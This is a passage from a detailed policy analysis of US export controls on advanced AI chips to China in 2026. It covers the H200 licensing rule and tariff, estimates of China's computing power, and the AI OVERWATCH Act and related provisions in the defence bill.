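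The two measures work together. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States after testing there. So the chips have to enter the country, and entering triggers the tariff:

1. Nvidia ships H200s from Taiwan to the United States and pays 25 percent of their declared value. On a chip declared at $20,000, that is $5,000.
2. An American laboratory tests a sample.
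3. Nvidia exports the chips to China under its BIS licence.

Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules this out. Importing the chips before re-exporting them probably has a legal purpose, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. CNAS suggests that an import tariff might get around the constitutional ban. Critics have questioned whether the tariff is lawful. If a court struck it down, the BIS rule would remain in force and the sales could continue without the payment.

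CNAS found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both the rule and the tariff, and took this as a sign that the administration meant to approve those two. The rule's performance limits also allow older chips such as the H100, which would bring in no tariff revenue.

### How much the sales could add to China's computing power

Supporters of codified limits say that these sales give China computing power it cannot make for itself. The most detailed estimate is the one CNAS published the day after the rule took effect. It counts in H200-equivalents and works out the largest quantity that the cap would allow:

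1. Epoch AI's data put Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s at 4.3 million by the end of 2025. CNAS takes two million of these to be H200s.
2. The United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025, and all other countries except China had 11.5 percent. The American share outside China is 74.4 ÷ 85.9, or about 87 percent, which CNAS rounds to 85.
3. Half of American H200 purchases is then 2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000.
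4. AMD's MI325X adds 97,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = about 41,000 H200-equivalents.

The total is about 890,000. If BIS also approved the older chips, it would be 2.3 million.

For comparison, CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. It averaged two forecasts after converting them to H200-equivalents by TPP. SemiAnalysis had forecast 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips because it expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit production. Bloomberg had forecast 600,000 of the 910C and 100,000 of the stronger 910D. The average implies that a 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H200 and that the two forecasts differ widely, at roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200-equivalents.

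On these figures, the sales could give China 2.3 times as much computing power as its own factories would produce in a year. CNAS adds that 890,000 H200s would have about twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre and nearly as much as OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025.

The calculation gives a sound upper limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes that BIS approves the full quota and that China accepts it. It also compares a lifetime quota with one year's production. If Chinese output stayed at 390,000 a year, it would total 780,000 over two years, nearly as much as the quota. CNAS concedes that America's lead would still widen if US computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed. At that rate, US computing power would grow about 16-fold over 30 months.

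CNAS is more worried about the next concession. An administration that has allowed H200 sales for a fee will hear the same arguments for Blackwell, and each step would be harder to refuse than the last. This is the best reason to put a limit into law, since the officials who wrote the January rule can change it.

Chinese researchers also describe computing power as their main constraint. According to Khawam, Alibaba's leading AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most and blamed the shortage of chips.

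### Whether limits strengthen Huawei

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei. Administration officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, which they thought would help Huawei, according to a news report on LexisNexis. David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which give Washington some leverage, than to push China into building its own. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

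Behind this is a claim about money as well as software habits, since each order that Huawei wins pays for its next design.

The other side's case comes with more numbers. The main figure in favour of selling comes from Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, who wrote in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He gives no source for it. If it is right, Chinese output has grown faster than CNAS expected:

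- If every chip was as strong as a 910C, the shipments were worth 572,000 × 0.76, or about 430,000 H200-equivalents. That is more in six months than CNAS forecast for all Chinese makers in the whole year.
- If the average chip was half as strong, they were worth about 220,000, and two such half-years would still beat the forecast.

CNAS reports that Huawei probably obtained nearly three million TSMC-made chips through a front company, and some of the accelerators in these shipments may contain those chips rather than Chinese-made ones. If so, part of Huawei's growth came from a failure of export enforcement and is weak evidence of what a ban does.

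Timing is a bigger problem for Tiahrt's argument. Huawei's shipments rose while Washington was willing to sell H200s and Beijing was keeping most of them out, so American permission did not slow Huawei down. When the SAFE Chips Act appeared, Gregory Allen of CSIS said in remarks carried by The Jerusalem Post that China would try to end its reliance on American chips whatever Washington did, and that selling would only make the change faster and easier. Ian Bremmer made a similar argument a year later in GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. He noted that China was already dependent on American chips, as the smuggling showed, and was spending heavily on its own industry anyway.

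A better version of the argument for sales depends on how many chips Huawei could sell without American competition. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, H200s take no orders from it, and nearly all their computing power is a net gain for China. If Huawei has chips left over, H200s replace some of them, so China gains less and Huawei loses revenue. The memory shortage suggests that Huawei was selling everything it made in early 2026. It is more likely to have chips left over as its factories expand, and Beijing's behaviour suggests that it was already protecting Huawei's future orders. On present evidence, sales in 2026 would have added a lot to China's computing power and taken little from Huawei.

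Tiahrt also warns that export rules set by statute are hard to change. In 1998 he and a majority in Congress voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign makers began to advertise satellites without American parts, and it took Congress nearly 15 years to undo the change. He was arguing against the chip measures in the 2026 defence bill, and his objection applies only weakly to the SAFE Chips Act. The satellite rules got in the way of sales to friendly countries, while the Act covers only a handful of adversaries and companies based there. The bill would also have let Commerce change the thresholds after 30 months without another act of Congress.

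### What China bought

In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country, while the government told companies to buy it only when necessary. Some analysts thought this was bargaining, including McGuire, who called it almost certainly a negotiating tactic because Chinese companies badly needed the chips.

The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.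 About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

Even if all ten buyers had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, about 11 percent of the CNAS ceiling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 280,000 in 2025. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong, which American controls no longer block, the total would rise to about 700,000, or nearly 80 percent of the ceiling.

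Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. This covers all the licensed chips of the H200's generation, not just the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, it would pay for about 96,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Most of that stock must therefore have been sold in other quarters or not yet counted as sales.

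On 17 November, Colette Kress of Nvidia said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, said China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

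The January rule has therefore increased China's computing power much less than its critics feared, mostly because of decisions in Beijing that could be reversed at any time. American policy could also change again. Trump suggested that month that Nvidia might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the SAFE Chips Act had become law in January 2026, its freeze would have ended before the earliest of those sales, and Commerce could then have raised the thresholds after a vote of officials and a briefing to two committees.

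## The AI OVERWATCH Act in the House and the Senate (December 2025 to April 2026)

Ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review each such sale before it went ahead. Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which added a ban on the strongest chips to the bill in January 2026. In April, six senators introduced their own version, which kept the ban and the advance notice to Congress but left out the clause letting Congress block a sale.

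### The model: how Congress reviews arms sales

Mast wanted Congress to oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). Since 1976 the executive branch has had to notify Congress before approving a major arms sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

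Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) as H.R. 6875 on 18 December 2025. It would require a BIS licence to send any covered chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, or to send one anywhere else if the receiving company or its ultimate parent is based in one of these countries. BIS could not issue general licences, which allow a whole class of sales without individual applications.

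BIS would send a licence application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving it. The file would include the number of chips, the buyer, the licence conditions and certifications about the sale. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within those 30 days, BIS could not issue the licence.

### Why the review has to survive a veto

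Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers, and the President can veto it. Congress cannot write a law that lets it skip this process, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an executive decision only with a measure that goes to the President like any other law.

The President would probably veto a resolution blocking a chip sale, because his own Commerce Department would have proposed the sale. Overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted, so 34 senators could sustain the veto and let the sale proceed.

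The 30-day window makes this even harder. H.R. 6875 would apply the Senate's 1976 rules for arms sales, which limit debate and let senators pull a resolution out of committee after about ten days. The President would have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution passed by both chambers, which could use up 11 or 12 of the 30 days. Congress would therefore have to finish its first votes by about the middle of the window to leave time for an override.

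Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales, and none has ever blocked a sale, as Khawam notes. Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a rival House bill in August 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) would allow a chip sale to China only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it, so Congress could stop a sale by not acting.

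The review in Mast's bill could still influence sales in other ways. It would give two committees a detailed file on every proposed sale, and Senate rules would let opponents force a vote that put senators on record. Much of lawmakers' influence over arms sales comes earlier, when the State Department shows Congress a proposed sale in confidence, typically for 20 to 40 days. If a committee leader objects, the department generally holds the sale until the two resolve the objection.

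Khawam doubts that this practice would carry over to chips. It is voluntary and works only while both sides want it to. In February 2025 the administration ignored a committee objection and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Officials who want to sell chips to China would have even less reason to cooperate with a law designed to restrain them.

### What the House committee changed

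The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. It first adopted a substitute text from Mast without objection. Mast said he had based the substitute partly on technical assistance from the administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

The main addition was a second tier of "restricted" chips that BIS could never license for a country of concern. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill in December to prohibit H200 sales outright. He accepted review of H200 sales in exchange for the ban on stronger chips, which he said would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* also described a two-year ban.

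As with the 30 months in the SAFE Chips Act, that description is misleading, because the ban has no end date. Commerce could not change the thresholds for two years, starting only when the administration submitted a national AI strategy to Congress. After those two years, the ban would continue until officials raised the thresholds.

The table compares the two House texts with the bill that senators introduced in April.

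| | House, introduced December 2025 | House committee, January 2026 | Senate, introduced April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the strongest chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 around the summer recess | 30 days, or 60 around the summer recess |
| Power to block a sale | Joint resolution, with fast-track rules | Joint resolution | None |
| Countries | Six named | Five named; the Secretary of State may add others under an American arms embargo | As in the House committee text |
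| Thresholds fixed for | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

The committee's agreement on the bill did not extend to whether H200s should be sold to China. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, offered a non-binding statement that such sales endanger national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Mast said the statement would disregard the conditions the bill placed on sales. Most Republicans on the committee were evidently willing to let Congress review the President's policy but not to condemn it.

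The bill then needed time on the House floor. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who largely controls the schedule, had not taken a position on it when the committee voted.

### The Senate bill: notice and certifications

Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. Like the House texts, it would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act. BIS would have to send the two committees the application and the proposed licence, and make these certifications:

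1. Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly. The government must also have no information suggesting otherwise.
2. The sale will not harm the American defence industrial base, including the supply of chips and memory to American buyers.
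3. The sale will not harm America's technology leadership or its advantage over the buyer's country in total computing power.
4. The sale will not harm national security.

BIS would also have to supply the analysis behind each certification and a technical assessment of how the sale would affect America's lead in AI. The Director of National Intelligence could add a dissenting assessment.

The January rule relies largely on statements by exporters and buyers. The Senate bill would require the government to certify the same matters, and the first certification would be very hard to make honestly. It covers a buyer's past as well as its future, so a cloud company that had once worked for the Chinese military would not qualify. The Defense Department already lists Tencent, one of the first H200 buyers, as a Chinese military company, so an official would struggle to certify that the government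 had no information against it.

The third certification would be even harder to meet if officials read it literally. On the shares that CNAS used, the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025 and all other countries except China had 11.5 percent, so China had 14.1 percent:

- Before a sale, the American advantage is 74.4 ÷ 14.1, or about 5.3 to 1.
- If sales raised China's total by 10 percent, it would be 74.4 ÷ 15.5, or about 4.8 to 1.

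Any sale to China reduces this ratio by some amount, so a strict reading would rule out every licence. The bill does not settle whether that reading is correct, and officials who wanted to sell would argue that only a significant reduction counts, or that American growth would make up for it.

It also leaves the judgement to the bureau that proposes the licence, together with the other departments that review exports. The committees could criticise a weak certification, but the bill provides no way to challenge it in court and no penalty for a careless one.

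The Senate bill's supply requirement is looser than that of the first House text, H.R. 6875, which would have required BIS to certify that major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, were plentiful enough to meet all American demand. BIS could hardly have done so, because SK Hynix's memory for 2026 was already sold out. The Senate bill's test is only whether the sale would do harm.

BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year under the January rule. To approve them all, it would have to prepare about two of these files a week, and the bill provides no money for that work.

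### Ending current licences and pausing new ones

The Senate bill would cancel every existing licence for covered chips going to a country of concern, a step the SAFE Chips Act did not include. The Senate bill does not order the return of chips already delivered.

The bill would be harder to apply to chips in transit. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which the bill treats as part of China. If the bill had been law by then, handing those chips to a new owner on the mainland would probably have counted as a transfer that needed a new licence. A buyer that already owned its chips would have had a better argument for moving them without one.

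BIS would then have to refuse all new applications for covered chips, each within one business day, until 14 days after Commerce had given Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would set out how the government meant to win the AI race and how foreign access to American chips would affect its chances. It would also have to include an estimate of how capable AI in countries like China would be if they had to rely on their own chips.

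The Senate bill would require the Commerce Secretary, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence, to determine whether China would stop or reduce its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. This would test the administration's main argument for sales. H.R. 6875 assigned the task to the Director, whereas under the Senate bill the department that issues the licences would make the initial assessment.

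The bill sets no deadline for the strategy. This would give the administration control over three dates, as an example shows. Suppose that the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 March:

- On 15 March 2027 the pause would end, and BIS could consider new applications.
- If BIS notified Congress of a sale on 1 April, it could issue the licence on 1 May. If it sent the notice on 15 July, the longer summer period would apply and the earliest date would be 13 September.
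- From 1 March 2029 Commerce could begin to change the thresholds.

The bill lists the topics the strategy must cover but sets no standard of quality, so a Commerce Department that wanted to allow sales could submit a thin strategy within weeks. If it opposed sales, it could keep the pause in place indefinitely by submitting nothing. Delay would also keep the thresholds fixed for longer, because the 24 months start when the strategy is submitted. The current administration, whose term ends on 20 January 2029, could loosen the thresholds only if it submitted the strategy before 20 January 2027. Khawam thinks provisions like these would take up most of Trump's second term.

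Even after the 24 months, Commerce could make a change only if the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of officials from several departments, approved it by majority vote. Commerce would also have to consult the two congressional committees at least 30 days ahead, send Congress an updated strategy and avoid any harm to national security.

### Which chips fall into which tier

A chip is "covered" if it already falls in BIS's control categories for advanced AI chips or closely resembles one that does. It is also covered if it meets any of the SAFE Chips Act's three processing tests (a TPP of 4,800, a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2) or the GAIN AI Act's stricter memory bandwidth test (1,400 gigabytes per second).

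A covered chip is "restricted", and therefore banned, if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it meets any of the three processing tests. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both tiers.

Chipmakers usually publish speeds in trillions of operations a second on 16-bit numbers. These figures count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so multiplying them by 16 gives the TPP.

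*GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) listed the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second before the chip was on sale. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 short of 2,400. With a die of about 814 square millimetres, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, so it does not meet the third test either. However, its memory bandwidth alone is enough for the bill to cover it, as under the GAIN AI Act. *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) likewise described the first House bill as covering chips equal to the H20 or better.

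The H200 performs about 988 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 988 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Its density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or 19.4. The H200 is far above the covered thresholds but below both limits for a ban, though its density is only 8 percent below the limit.

The **B200** is a Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists its speed as 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. That is 1.7 times the limit of 21,000, so BIS would have to refuse every licence.

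| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | about 4,000 | Covered, so notice and certifications |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | about 4,800 | Covered, so notice and certifications |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 21 or more | above the limit | Banned |
| An H200 copy launched in 2027 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | about 4,800 | Banned |

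The density limit stops a chipmaker from selling half of a Blackwell B200 as a separate chip. The B200 has two dies, and one die alone would have a TPP of 18,000, below 21,000, but the same density as the whole chip. Chipmaking machines cannot print a die much larger than 858 square millimetres, so that density is at least 18,000 ÷ 858, or about 21.

Nvidia planned a single-die chip for China, the B30A. According to the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. That implies a TPP above 28,000, enough to ban it on processing power alone. It would also count as a new chip, because Nvidia had not put it on sale by January 2026.

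The date rule is meant to end the cycle in which Nvidia designs each new chip to fit just under the limits. But the tests for new chips leave out memory bandwidth, so a chip launched in 2027 with the H20's processing power and twice its memory bandwidth would be covered but not banned. BIS would have to review each sale.

The SAFE Chips Act would have left the H20 alone and barred the H200. The Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act would put both chips through the same review, making it stricter than the SAFE Chips Act on the H20 and more lenient on the H200.

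### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would also revive the licence exemption for trusted American companies from the November version of the GAIN AI Act. The main conditions are the same, but the Senate bill adds "robust know-your-customer standards", meaning checks on who is using the chips, and a preference for suppliers whose factories support chipmaking in America.

The exemption would not apply to Hong Kong, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, whereas H.R. 6875 excluded only its six countries of concern. BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the rules, and would have to consider extending the exemption to some allied countries.

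Supporters see this as the other half of the policy, because it would help Microsoft or Amazon build data centres in friendly countries. The customer checks could also expose a Chinese company that rented computing time from one of them. But the bill does not forbid such rentals, and the checks apply only to companies that seek the exemption, so foreign-owned data centres would remain a gap, as under the earlier bills. The White House later supplied language on overseas data centres for the version in the defence bill, according to The Korea Times.

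### What the Senate bill leaves out

S. 4456 would make BIS wait 30 days after notifying Congress, but it does not specify what Congress could do in that time. Congress could still pass a law to block a particular sale, but without fast-track rules, the Senate majority leader could decline to schedule a vote and opponents could filibuster. If the law passed even a day after BIS issued the licence, the first chips might already have shipped.

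The sponsors' summary of the bill, in *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), lists the ban, the certifications and the exemption for trusted companies, but does not mention blocking a sale.

The House's resolution would almost certainly have needed a two-thirds majority anyway, so the Senate bill mainly gives up the guaranteed vote, which could have embarrassed senators who supported a sale. The Senate bill's stronger restraints are the ban and the certifications, which need no further action by Congress. Mast's amendment to the defence bill of June 2026 made a similar change, keeping the joint resolution but dropping the fast-track rules.

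### Objections and replies

David Sacks, the President's AI adviser, objected to the bill by sharing a post claiming that it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, and adding "Correct." Mast answered that the President's own restrictions were worth continuing. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), he wrote that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that he advised against it.

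Sacks was right that the bill would reduce the President's freedom, which is its purpose, but it would limit only his freedom to loosen export controls. He could still refuse any sale, tighten any rule or cancel any licence without asking Congress.

No version of the bill would let Congress approve a sale that BIS had refused, contrary to the activist Laura Loomer's warning that Hakeem Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales to China if Democrats won the House. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Jeffries then called for keeping the chip restrictions in the defence bill.

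Loomer's post was one of many. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* traced the start of the campaign to 15 January, the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* reports that over a dozen conservative accounts attacked the bill within 27 hours. They used similar phrases, and two posts contained the same error, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI", which is good evidence that those two came from a shared text.

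The evidence about who paid is much weaker. Johnston thinks a public relations firm, probably Influenceable, ran a paid operation. Mast publicly blamed Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed the bill, but the investigation did not identify a funder and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The campaign may have backfired. An unnamed source quoted in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* said the campaign had improved the bill's chances, and the lopsided committee vote followed within a week.

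Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, told the committee that Congress "is not a good regulator" and that a review at the end of the licensing process could delay production. He suggested moving the review to the start. That would delay sellers less, but the committees would be judging a sale before officials had settled its conditions, which are much of the information they need.

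No President could waive the ban on restricted chips, even in an emergency. Khawam defends the missing waiver because he finds it hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending AI chips to Russia or Iran. He is less sure about the ban itself, because statutes tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have weakened. He sees a strong case for reviewing frontier chips sale by sale instead. Todd Tiahrt's warning about the 1998 satellite law was also based on the concern that laws outlast their reasons.

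Khawam's alternative, a review, is open to a veto, so a President determined to sell Blackwell chips would need only 34 senators on his side. Under the ban he would have to wait until the thresholds could change, then win over other departments and explain himself to Congress. Supporters who think these sales would be a serious mistake therefore have good reason to prefer the ban. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) argues for the ban with a scenario in which China buys three million H200s in 2026, more than three times what the January rule's cap would allow by CNAS's calculation. Because the scenario overstates what the H200 rule permits, it is a better argument against leaving the next rule, perhaps one for Blackwell, to the executive branch alone.

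## Chip export bills in the defence bill for 2027 (July to December 2026)

In July 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act went into the Senate's annual defence bill along with the Chip Security Act, which contains the tracking mandate, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. The House passed a defence bill with no equivalent provisions. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed to all three. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the public knew its contents only from press reports and the sponsors' summaries.

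### Into the Senate's version

Senators can file any number of amendments to the defence bill, and most never get a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July prints more than 100 amendments to the 2027 bill, S. 4784. These amendments were held in case the Senate took them up. Proposals in the manager's amendment do not have to wait to be taken up separately. Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chairman, agreed to put Tom Cotton's version of the Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act was also included, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a 14 July press release from Senator Jim Banks's office.

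The package stalled the same day, when Senate Democrats voted against opening debate. They objected to the Iran war and the size of the budget, not to the chip measures. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, had introduced the MATCH Act with the Republican Pete Ricketts and two other senators. The bill then remained stalled until after the November elections.

The House passed its own defence bill eight days later. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), it lacked comparable provisions, although Bill Huizenga and Brian Mast had both written amendments for it. Any chip limits in the final bill therefore had to come from the Senate. The GAIN AI Act had been in the same position a year earlier, but with the advantage that the full Senate had passed it.

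### What changed in the AI OVERWATCH Act

S. 4456, the April Senate bill, would freeze the thresholds for its ban for 24 months. The July version shortened the freeze to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a press report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted.

Accounts differ on whether the ban ends after 18 months. Banks's press release says that the bill extends the President's ban "for 18 months", which suggests an expiry date. Eastland reported on 4 December that the ban would last at least that long. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the version that lawmakers circulated in November as a permanent ban. The accounts would nearly agree if the new text keeps the structure of S. 4456, as seems most likely. Under that bill, the ban has no end date but Commerce may change the thresholds after a fixed period. The press had already described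 the earlier 24-month freeze as a two-year ban, and Eastland's sources said the bills changed little in the final talks. Leaders have not yet released the text, so an expiry date remains possible.

Either way, the missing six months matter because President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the freeze still runs from the date of the strategy, and Commerce submits the strategy on 1 March 2027, the thresholds could first change on 1 September 2028 instead of 1 March 2029, leaving Trump more than four months in office. The deadline for submitting a strategy that would let him loosen the thresholds himself would move from January to July 2027. The freeze could also end before November 2028, about the earliest date he has suggested for selling Blackwell chips to China.

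The certifications seem to have become easier too. Banks's summary of the July text leaves out the two hardest in S. 4456, on the buyer's support for China's military and on the American lead in computing power. According to the summary, Commerce would certify that a sale does none of the following:

- undermine American supply or divert factory capacity anywhere in the world
- violate existing controls on users and uses
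- help unauthorised parties gain remote access

These conditions closely follow the January rule on H200 sales, and Banks's office says the bill codifies it. As in S. 4456, though, the government would have to vouch for the sale. A sale to Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company, would be unlikely to pass the test in S. 4456 but might not violate "existing" controls. The stricter conditions may still be in the bill's text, since a press release can leave out clauses.

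Banks's summary also does not mention cancelling current licences, which S. 4456 would do. Records that Mast released on 19 November show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. In January, CNAS had calculated that the volume cap would allow at most about 890,000 H200-equivalents. The records count chips instead, so the comparison is rough, but Commerce seems to have approved close to the full quota within four months. None of these chips had shipped by 11 May, so a bill that left the licences in force would still allow most of the quota to be shipped if Beijing let the chips in.

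| | S. 4456, April 2026 | Senate package, July 2026 | Reports of November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest chips | Banned, thresholds fixed for 24 months after the strategy | Banned, period cut to 18 months | Banned for at least 18 months, or permanently |
| Certificate for weaker chips | No support for China's military; no harm to supply, the US lead or security | No harm to supply or factory capacity; no breach of existing controls; no unauthorised remote access | Few changes reported |
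| Chinese firms renting chips abroad | No general limit | Covered only through the certificate, in Banks's summary | New limits on remote access |

### Renting chips in foreign data centres

The earlier bills on sales left Chinese developers free to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. The text for the final defence bill includes provisions against this. Eastland says Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported them. The Korea Times reported that Mast said on 9 November that the White House had added such provisions. The available reports do not describe how they would work or the minimum size of rental they would cover.

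Commerce acted first. On 16 November it issued an interim final rule, effective three days later, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or with a parent there. For comparison:

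- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 B200s

This is a low threshold for companies that train large models on many thousands of chips. But if it applies to each data centre separately, a developer could rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites. Splitting the chips this way would make it much harder to train one large model, but it would have little effect on running a finished model for users, since each site can serve its own share of requests.

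The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. An operator may need a licence if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, according to Kasanmascheff. Otherwise, a data centre could truthfully say it had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips and then sign one up the following month.

Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, except for certain companies with American ties. Exports to the United Arab Emirates need one too, except in transactions among preapproved companies. Like the first draft of the GAIN AI Act, these requirements let BIS examine buyers before export but give it more applications to review.

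The rule works through controls on the chips because American export law mainly regulates goods, software and technology, and renting computing time does not clearly export any of them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require a licence for remote access itself if it decided that the use of the equipment posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to Kasanmascheff, Aaron Bartnick of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy has explained how this power could extend to the rental of computing time.

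| | Commerce rule | Remote Access Security Act | AI OVERWATCH text, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Supplying chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, or turning chips there to that use | Remote access itself | Remote access by Chinese firms to advanced chips abroad |
| What Commerce must do | Enforce its own rule, which it can rewrite | Nothing, unless it finds a serious risk and chooses to act | Probably enforce a limit set by Congress |
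| Status on 4 December 2026 | In force since 19 November | Passed by the House only | Cleared for the final defence bill |

The House bill would give Commerce a power it may never use. The rule already restricts sales, but the next change of policy could remove it. A statutory limit would be more durable than either, provided its threshold is at least as strict as the rule's. A clause that banned renting only for Blackwell-class chips would leave older chips to the rule, even though a large cluster of H100s or H200s is also useful for training.

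### The MATCH Act

Limits on chip sales to China are much less effective if China can make enough good chips itself. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is meant to prevent this by restricting the tools Chinese chip factories can buy. The most important tools are lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

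The Netherlands already stops ASML from selling China its extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines, which are its best, and its better deep-ultraviolet ones. The MATCH Act would cover most of the rest. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from Amuse on X, a newsletter that opposes the act, the Senate text (amendment 6585) covers every deep-ultraviolet immersion machine and singles out factories tied to SMIC, Huawei and China's large memory makers. American officials would first ask allies to adopt equivalent controls, and if an ally did not, Commerce would apply American controls to that country's companies.

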